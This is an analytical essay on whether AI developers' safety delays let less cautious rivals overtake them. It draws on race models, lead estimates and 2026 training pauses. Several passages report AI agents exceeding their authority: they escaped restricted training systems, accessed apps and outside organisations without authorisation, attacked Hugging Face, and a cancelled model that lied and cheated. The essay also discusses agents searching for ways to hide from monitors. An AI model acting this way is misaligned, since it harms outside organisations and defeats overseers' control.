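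The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. A single Unsafe move is enough to win the entire prize against a rival that always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that move carries a setback risk of 6.7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. Its expected payoff is about 103 points in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize. A participant who understood this would have seen little difference between the two groups.

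In analyses they had not registered in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han also found that participants were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the main regression with all interactions, an opponent's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply from someone who had just played Safe in a race of average closeness. In a model of the registered type, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

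The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. If both players had just played Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was significant when the regression included each participant's first move (*p* = 0.048) but not without it (*p* = 0.113). Among people who had just played Unsafe, however, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to play Unsafe again. In a regression without interactions, being ahead was also associated with slightly more Unsafe play. These results better support the claim that race position mattered in some situations than the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

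The rules also gave participants who were behind a reason to play Unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so someone certain to lose could collect the higher payoff from an Unsafe move at no risk. An AI developer that fell behind would not have this protection if a disaster, whether its own or another company's, could harm everyone. The researchers list the focus on private risk and the short, stylised race among the study's limitations. They also warn that their regressions don't show that one move caused the next.

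The model built to explain the results has four strategies. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and the other two copy the opponent's last move but start differently. The version that fits best assumes so much random behaviour that the strategies' payoffs hardly affect which ones spread. It reproduces the small difference between the 60% and 90% groups, but it is not strong evidence that people used these strategies.

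The experiment's rules made careless work faster, so it can't show whether careless work is faster in practice. It provides some evidence that people become careless when others are, even when a setback could cost them their winnings. If companies behave the same way, a rival's visible shortcut could do damage before the rival catches up, by leading others to take shortcuts too.

Other work suggests that the risk depends on how far behind a rival is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states racing to deploy a technology whose risks they share. A state that is far behind, or not very hostile, doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up. A hostile state close behind the leader is willing to cut corners on safety. A careful leader with a hostile rival therefore faces the greatest danger when its lead is small, and the shared risk falls if the rival catches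 up.

### When safety does not cost speed

In all of these models, anyone who gives up safety gains speed or performance. This is often true, but NASA's Cleanroom programmers showed no obvious loss of speed, and a boundary like seL4's need not delay retraining. If safety work prevents failures that would otherwise have stopped research, the careful developer may be faster. When *s* is 1 or less, the rival never catches up, so *L* / (*s* − 1) has no meaningful answer.

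How much safety work slows a developer also depends on money. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a "safety tax" on developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. If a developer spends 20% of its budget on safety and its rival spends nothing on safety, the developer needs a budget 25% larger than its rival's to spend as much on performance (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). A leading company with more money than its rivals can pay the tax for some time without falling behind, unless the safety check takes time that money can't shorten.

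Making safety easier to achieve does not necessarily reduce the risk of disaster. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this problem. Suppose a company accepts a 10% risk of disaster, and a new technique halves the risk at every level of performance. If the company changes nothing else, its risk falls to 5%. But it could also build a more powerful system until its risk is back at 10%, and competition gives it a reason to do so. This is risk compensation, which researchers also discuss in connection with seat belts and bicycle helmets.

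According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety advance. The post describes an exception for companies already so careless that they have pushed performance as far as they can afford. These companies can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so the risk falls. Small safety improvements may therefore help most in an industry that gives little attention to safety. The post adds that an improvement could raise the total risk above its original level, but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

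Risk compensation is a reason to combine better verification tools with a rule about how much risk is acceptable. Faster proofs would shorten a careful developer's delay, but without such a rule, the developer could use the time saved to build something more dangerous.

None of these models represents verification. In Armstrong's model, a higher safety level directly reduces the chance of disaster, but a proof may take months and only confirm what was already true. A proof that finds serious bugs, as the seL4 proof did, is closer to what the models describe.

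### When mutual caution pays

A developer's fear of being overtaken depends on what it expects its rival to do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue, without a formal model, that developers are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, gain from being careful together, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by being careless alone, and suffer if everyone is careless.

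An example with invented payoffs shows how these conditions depend on one another, with trust helping only after something else has made carelessness less attractive. Suppose each of two developers gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 4. Each developer then gets 1 more by being careless, whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help. Now suppose that customers and courts punish carelessness enough to reduce the 4 to 2. Being careful is then the better choice for a developer that believes there is more than a 50% chance that the other will be careful too. If a developer that is careful alone also gets 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold falls to about 33%.

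In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when two companies that care only about their own profits would slow down without a law requiring it. They published the model in September 2026, after Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier. Each company can switch at any time to any speed between a complete pause and full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of what safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

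If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and when companies are more willing to wait for profits.

Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both companies went at full speed, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers their annual profit growth by 10 percentage points. If the companies start level with each other and with safety research, they earn more by pacing only if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. If safety research could keep up with three quarters of full speed, this threshold would fall to about 5%. Even when the risk is above the threshold, racing can remain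 an equilibrium, because a company that expects its rival to race may do best to race too.

The companies in this model ignore harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the companies took some of that harm into account. A risk of a few percent a year could be far too high for the public yet too low to make profit-seeking companies slow down voluntarily.

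In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind goes at full speed. The leader advances some distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or the rival catches up. Once the rival has caught up, both companies pause if they are not too far beyond the safe level. The leader gives up its lead, but the rival does not go on to overtake it, because the danger affects the rival as well and gives it a reason to stop. So premise 3 could be true and the conclusion still false.

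Pacing becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, more information increases the danger, because teams choose only once and can use it only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep choosing, so they can also use information to check that a rival has slowed down and to respond if it hasn't. A developer that reveals its progress when no one has agreed to slow down is closer to Armstrong's case.

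A model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: companies prefer profits sooner, they ignore some of the danger to others, and they want to win the contest. Only the third concerns overtaking. Even a company with no fear of its rivals might therefore move too fast for the public's safety, and an agreement that removed that fear would solve only part of the problem. The paper also summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. This is consistent with Armstrong's results for larger numbers of teams.

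Some authors argue that racing itself adds to the danger, whoever wins. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If developers reach a given level in 8 months instead of 12, safety researchers have four fewer months to work with the earlier systems. The loss would be smaller if more capable AI also sped up safety research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a country that starts a race may lose it, so trying to avoid being overtaken can lead to being overtaken.

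### What would have to be measured

Models can show which assumptions lead to a dangerous race and whether an argument is consistent, but they can't show that any real company is in such a race. For the claim about overtaking, they are most useful for comparing the safety a developer gains from verification with the chance of winning that it gives up.

Suppose a careful developer has an 80% chance of being first, and the risk of disaster is 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins. The overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. Verification would reduce the careful developer's own risk to 4% but also delay it. If the delay cut its chance of being first to 50%, the overall risk would still be 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%. Verification would therefore raise the overall risk only if it lowered the careful developer's chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points.

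These figures are invented, and the rival's risk has a large effect on the result. The table changes only that number.

| Rival's risk of disaster | Overall risk without verification | Overall risk with verification |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10.4% | 8% |
| 20% | 12% | 12% |
| 40% | 16% | 22% |

The calculation also assumes that the rival's behaviour stays the same. A rival that no longer feels pressured might become more careful, as in the example with Armstrong's rules, and then verification would look better than it does here.

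Some of these quantities are measurable. Release dates and test scores give estimates of the lead, and companies could find out how much a safety requirement slows them by applying it to randomly chosen projects and comparing their progress with that of the others. The comparison should count waiting time as well as hours of work, and include projects that researchers gave up because of the requirement.

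The risks of disaster are much harder to estimate because the disasters have not happened. Evaluations and incident reports can show whether one developer has weaker safeguards than another, but not whether their risks of disaster are 10% and 12% or 10% and 40%. Researchers could also check whether companies shorten their safety tests after a rival's release, or delay their own releases when a rival does. Both are worth checking because participants in the experiment tended to copy Safe moves as well as Unsafe ones.

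## Safety delays at AI developers and their lead over rivals

The third premise of the overtaking claim compares the length of a careful developer's delay with the length of its lead. Several research organisations now estimate how far ahead the leading AI models are. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for safety reasons, and those delays can be compared with the estimates.

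### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI calculated how long each model kept the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next seventeen models to take the top place, through June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

On those figures, a developer that stopped for two months would usually lose first place, but the figures include cases where a model lost it to a newer one from the same company. Three of the six longest leads ended that way, when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. OpenAI as a company led for 194 days, from the release of o1-mini in September 2024 to the release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference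 is within the margin of error.

The top two companies can be so close that their order means little. In Epoch AI's scores from June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.00, and each score's uncertainty range was more than 11 points wide. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 0.29-point gap equals about eight days of progress.

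Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are further behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which that day's best open-weight model would have matched the best model of any kind. The average lag was four months. This measure is generous to open-weight models, because it counts one as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of many recalculations from resampled test results. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

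Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be even larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and the leading companies do not always release their best models. This second reason matters for safety delays because a developer's lead in released models can differ from its lead in models it has built. Releasing a model late shortens the first lead but may not affect the second, while pausing training threatens both.

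The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in one dangerous ability, attacking computer systems. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

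AISI's estimate compares open-weight models with closed models they have already matched, so it does not predict how long they will take to match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. The lag may have grown by October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index, but two different measures can't establish a trend.

### Estimates for Chinese developers

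Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this, since V4 Pro scored 149.7, just below the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

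In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which seemed to close the gap. It beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website or app), and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as all but erased. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further and wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the British and American institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber abilities, so a developer can match its rivals in one ability while being months behind in another.

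Bloomberg Intelligence gave another optimistic estimate for China in October. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, its analyst put the best Chinese models only 3% behind, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. How much time that gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising. If the best score were rising by half a point a month, 2.3 points would represent between four and five months.

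By late November the reported gap had widened, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months. The article bases this projection on tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. One figure it cites in support, Epoch AI's six to seven months, applies only to cyber abilities.

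| Estimate | Models behind | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese | General | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese | General | Up to 9, projected |

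### Whether the developers behind are less careful

The claim about overtaking requires a rival that is both close and less cautious, and none of these estimates measures caution. Some evidence suggests that the Chinese open-weight developers take fewer precautions. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when asked again a few times. A developer that publishes a model's parameters also gives up the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a voluntary American framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

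Still, trailing developers are not necessarily careless. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, both much less capable than its best models. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta, whose models were behind the leaders, had delayed one over safety and security concerns. The containment failures that led to the 2026 pauses happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the top of the index. A model with weak safeguards may also do less harm than a more capable model with better ones, at least until its capabilities catch up.

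In mid-2026, Anthropic was the rival close enough to overtake OpenAI within weeks. It had a detailed safety policy and stopped some of its own work that summer. The developers with visibly weaker safeguards were several months behind. A delay of a few weeks could change whether OpenAI or Anthropic led, but only a much longer delay could put a less cautious developer ahead.

### The delays on record

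The first and longest delay was for GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after what the company described as six months of work on making it safer. The model then held the top place for almost a year. OpenAI had finished training it about 18 months before anyone released a better one, and spent about seven of those months preparing it for release. Few companies could train a model of that size at the time, so the same delay would be much riskier today.

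The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests and other efficiencies had made testing faster. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would presumably have missed them. The shorter tests are consistent with a fear of being overtaken, but companies also have other reasons to release products early.

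The delays of 2026 mostly affected training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which ended on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. OpenAI stopped again after a training incident on 20 September, and a week later it dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

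| Delay | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-4, 2022–23 | About 7 months after training | Public release | Other research and the launch of ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | 2 weeks | Reinforcement learning to prepare the latest models for release | Other research |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August 2026 | That run | Smaller runs and evaluations |
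| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Training in other environments |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | 11 days, to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Work on other models and two product launches |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 17 to 47 days | A release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and work on a successor |

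The last row counts from October, when the model was due, to 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The product launches in the row above were GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, dates them to the week before 29 September, during the pause. OpenAI could therefore keep selling new products while it was not training its most capable models.

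### How the pauses ended

Before restarting training, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research systems. They found several in software that OpenAI used and in services it had set up wrongly. The company repaired these and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, though its search could have missed one. Three weeks after the restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

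The 11 days also leave out a cost that continued after the restart. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI now bars internet access in frontier training, so researchers whose experiments relied on live web pages have presumably had to redesign or drop them. (NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but 20 September fits the length of the pause.)

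Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because the model was not good enough at what the company called "staying within scope and authorization". Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more capable and, by OpenAI's own ratings, more dangerous in some respects. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the company's first public model with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

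OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. By Epoch AI's release dates, the gap was 84 days between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, and 49 days between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Even with the cancelled release, the 75-day gap was therefore within OpenAI's usual range, though the company had planned a shorter one.

### Whether a rival gained

On 7 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading public model, with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware. But InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. OpenAI chose that comparison for its launch, and Artificial Analysis changed its scoring method during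 the autumn, so neither result settles whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead.

Even if Anthropic had a clear lead, it would be hard to attribute to the pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's training incident, and the model immediately ranked first on the same index. Anthropic must have trained it earlier, during a summer when both companies had stopped some of their work.

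The Chinese developers do not seem to have gained ground. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points in late November, behind every major American developer. If Tom's Hardware is right, the Chinese developers lost ground for reasons unrelated to safety at American companies, during the same months when OpenAI was pausing.

The pauses may also have hurt OpenAI's finances. Reuters reported on 29 September that the company was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By mid-November the figure was $1.25 trillion, and Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Investors could have lowered the valuation because of the pauses, the incidents behind them, or unrelated factors.

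### Comparing delays with leads

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 add up to 25 days. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If OpenAI would otherwise have matched that pace, and made no progress during the pauses, it would have lost about one point. That is more than the 0.29-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in June, but much less than the 8-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models.

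The third premise was therefore plausible for OpenAI's closest rival and false for the developers four to nine months behind. But a delay as long as GPT-4's, seven months, would use up the whole lead over Chinese developers on several of the estimates above.

This comparison has three limitations. First, none of the delays came from formal verification, which has taken years for large programs. Second, other research continued during each delay, so the developer probably lost less time than the full length of the delay. Third, Anthropic and Meta delayed work in the same months, so OpenAI was not the only developer slowing down.

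Fourth, nobody knows what would have happened without the pauses. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 in October and moved ahead of Anthropic, or it might have had to withdraw the model after customers found the faults that its own staff had found. Altman and Brockman thought the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. On the assumptions above, those 11 days amount to about 0.4 points, which is too small a difference for the index to detect.

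### Delays that haste caused

Both of OpenAI's training pauses were unplanned. In each case its models had got past their restrictions, and the company had to find out how and repair its systems. Those 25 days of delay resulted at least partly from OpenAI having been less careful earlier, so it makes little sense to attribute them to caution.

A safety check made in advance can save a developer time by preventing an accident that would stop its training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 50% chance of an accident that stops training for 25 days, and that a check reduces the chance to 10%. The check then saves an average of 0.4 × 25 = 10 days, so a developer that runs it will be faster on average if it takes less than 10 days. The calculation leaves out harm to others, and an accident can affect many organisations. OpenAI, for example, informed more than 100 organisations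 about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI might not have been able to avoid both pauses easily, because its agents found previously unknown weaknesses that earlier, less capable agents might have missed. A formally verified boundary like seL4's could rule out some of these weaknesses in advance, but the proof may not cover a service that engineers have misconfigured.

The decision about GPT-6.1 was different, because OpenAI's own tests revealed the problem before release. A faster developer could have sold the model in October. How much OpenAI gave up depends on whether customers would have valued a more capable assistant that went beyond its instructions, and on how much damage the assistant would have done.

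### Fear of being overtaken in company policy

The companies wrote the fear of being overtaken into their policies before anyone had shown that a safety delay let a less cautious rival get ahead. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to let it lower its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before using this clause, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

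The reasoning is about marginal risk, the harm a company adds to what would happen anyway. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding it achieves little. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because a company with a more capable model or many more users would add harm of its own.

The last condition would limit how far two companies with this clause could lower their safety standards in response to each other, since each would have to stay above the other. A third company with no such rule could still lead both to lower their standards close to its own. AISI's and The Decoder's findings about open-weight models suggest that the clause could one day apply, but only if a rival's model is dangerous enough to count as high-risk.

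In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports. In June, Epoch AI could not statistically distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI, so on that measure Anthropic had no lead and its policy did not require it to pause.

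If two companies each promise to pause only when well ahead, both will carry on while they are level, even if each would be happy to stop alongside the other. Promising to pause whenever the other does would avoid this, but each company would need a way to check that the other had really stopped.

Anthropic paused some of its training that summer, when it had no clear lead, so the new policy did not prevent caution. It did remove the advance commitment that outsiders and rivals could have relied on. In Armstrong's race model, most of the damage comes from a leader that reduces its own safety to stay ahead. These two clauses are the closest thing on record to that behaviour, but they only permit it, and OpenAI is not known to have used its clause.

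### Attempts to slow down together

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company need not slow it down much, and they could provide the verification that a mutual promise to pause requires.

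Amodei's later proposal, a wait of 60 to 90 days before building a successor, would be harder for one company to adopt alone. The wait is longer than the median stay of seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's index, so a company that waited while its rivals did not would often lose first place. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all waited, their ranking would not necessarily change.

In September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training runs as a long-term aim. These could be narrower than safety cases for releases, which have to cover what customers might do with a model. A safety case for a training run could aim to show only that the model never acts outside the systems assigned to it.

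The evidence OpenAI gathered before its October restart could go into such a case. It consists of attacks by its own agents, the repairs that followed, the block on internet access, and tests of its monitoring. Much of this would also apply to the next run on the same computers, so later cases should take less time than the first, unless a more capable model can defeat defences that held before. METR's and Redwood's findings show why somebody outside the company should examine the evidence too.

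On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor can determine whether a company followed its own rules, but one company's rules may still be stricter than another's.

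State laws are enforceable but require less. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Neither law sets a minimum testing period, so companies can comply whether they test for days or months. Each law covers every large developer that does business in its state, including those that would never have signed a voluntary accord.

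None of these measures binds a Chinese developer working in China. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. The channel could help each side learn about the other's accidents, but the agreement does not commit either side to slow down.

### The case against slowing

Critics of a slowdown can argue that it would shrink American companies' lead if only they accepted it. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to develop and a rule adds a wait of two to three months, during which all other development stops. If Chinese developers kept up the old American pace, they would gain two months in every eight, or three in every nine. A seven-month lead would last between 21 and 28 months. The two governments could reach an agreement in that time, but if they didn't, Chinese developers would catch up, and the models they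 have released so far have had weaker safeguards.

The calculation probably overstates the danger, because the followers' speed depends partly on the leaders. Many observers believe Chinese developers have relied on distillation, though several of the companies deny it. If they do rely on it, an American company that releases its models later also gives them less to copy. Some other research would also continue while a company waited to build a successor.

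AISI's results support another objection, that safety delays shorten the time defenders have to repair their systems with the best closed models before open-weight models give attackers similar abilities without safeguards. If an American company releases a model two months late and open-weight developers are not delayed, defenders lose two of the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag. Axios reported that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in April that models able to cripple governments and businesses were months away, not years. A developer could reduce the loss of preparation time by giving defenders early access while holding back the public release. OpenAI did something close to this with the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

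Supporters of open models object to restrictions for a similar reason. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The Next Web also cites a critic who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

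OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that called for a slower pace in September, were in the lead, and a rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the existing order. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, a position that also suits his company, Meta, which was behind. A regulator could reduce the role of self-interest by tying the length of a wait to a model's capabilities, so that a developer with less capable models would face shorter waits, or none, until it caught up.
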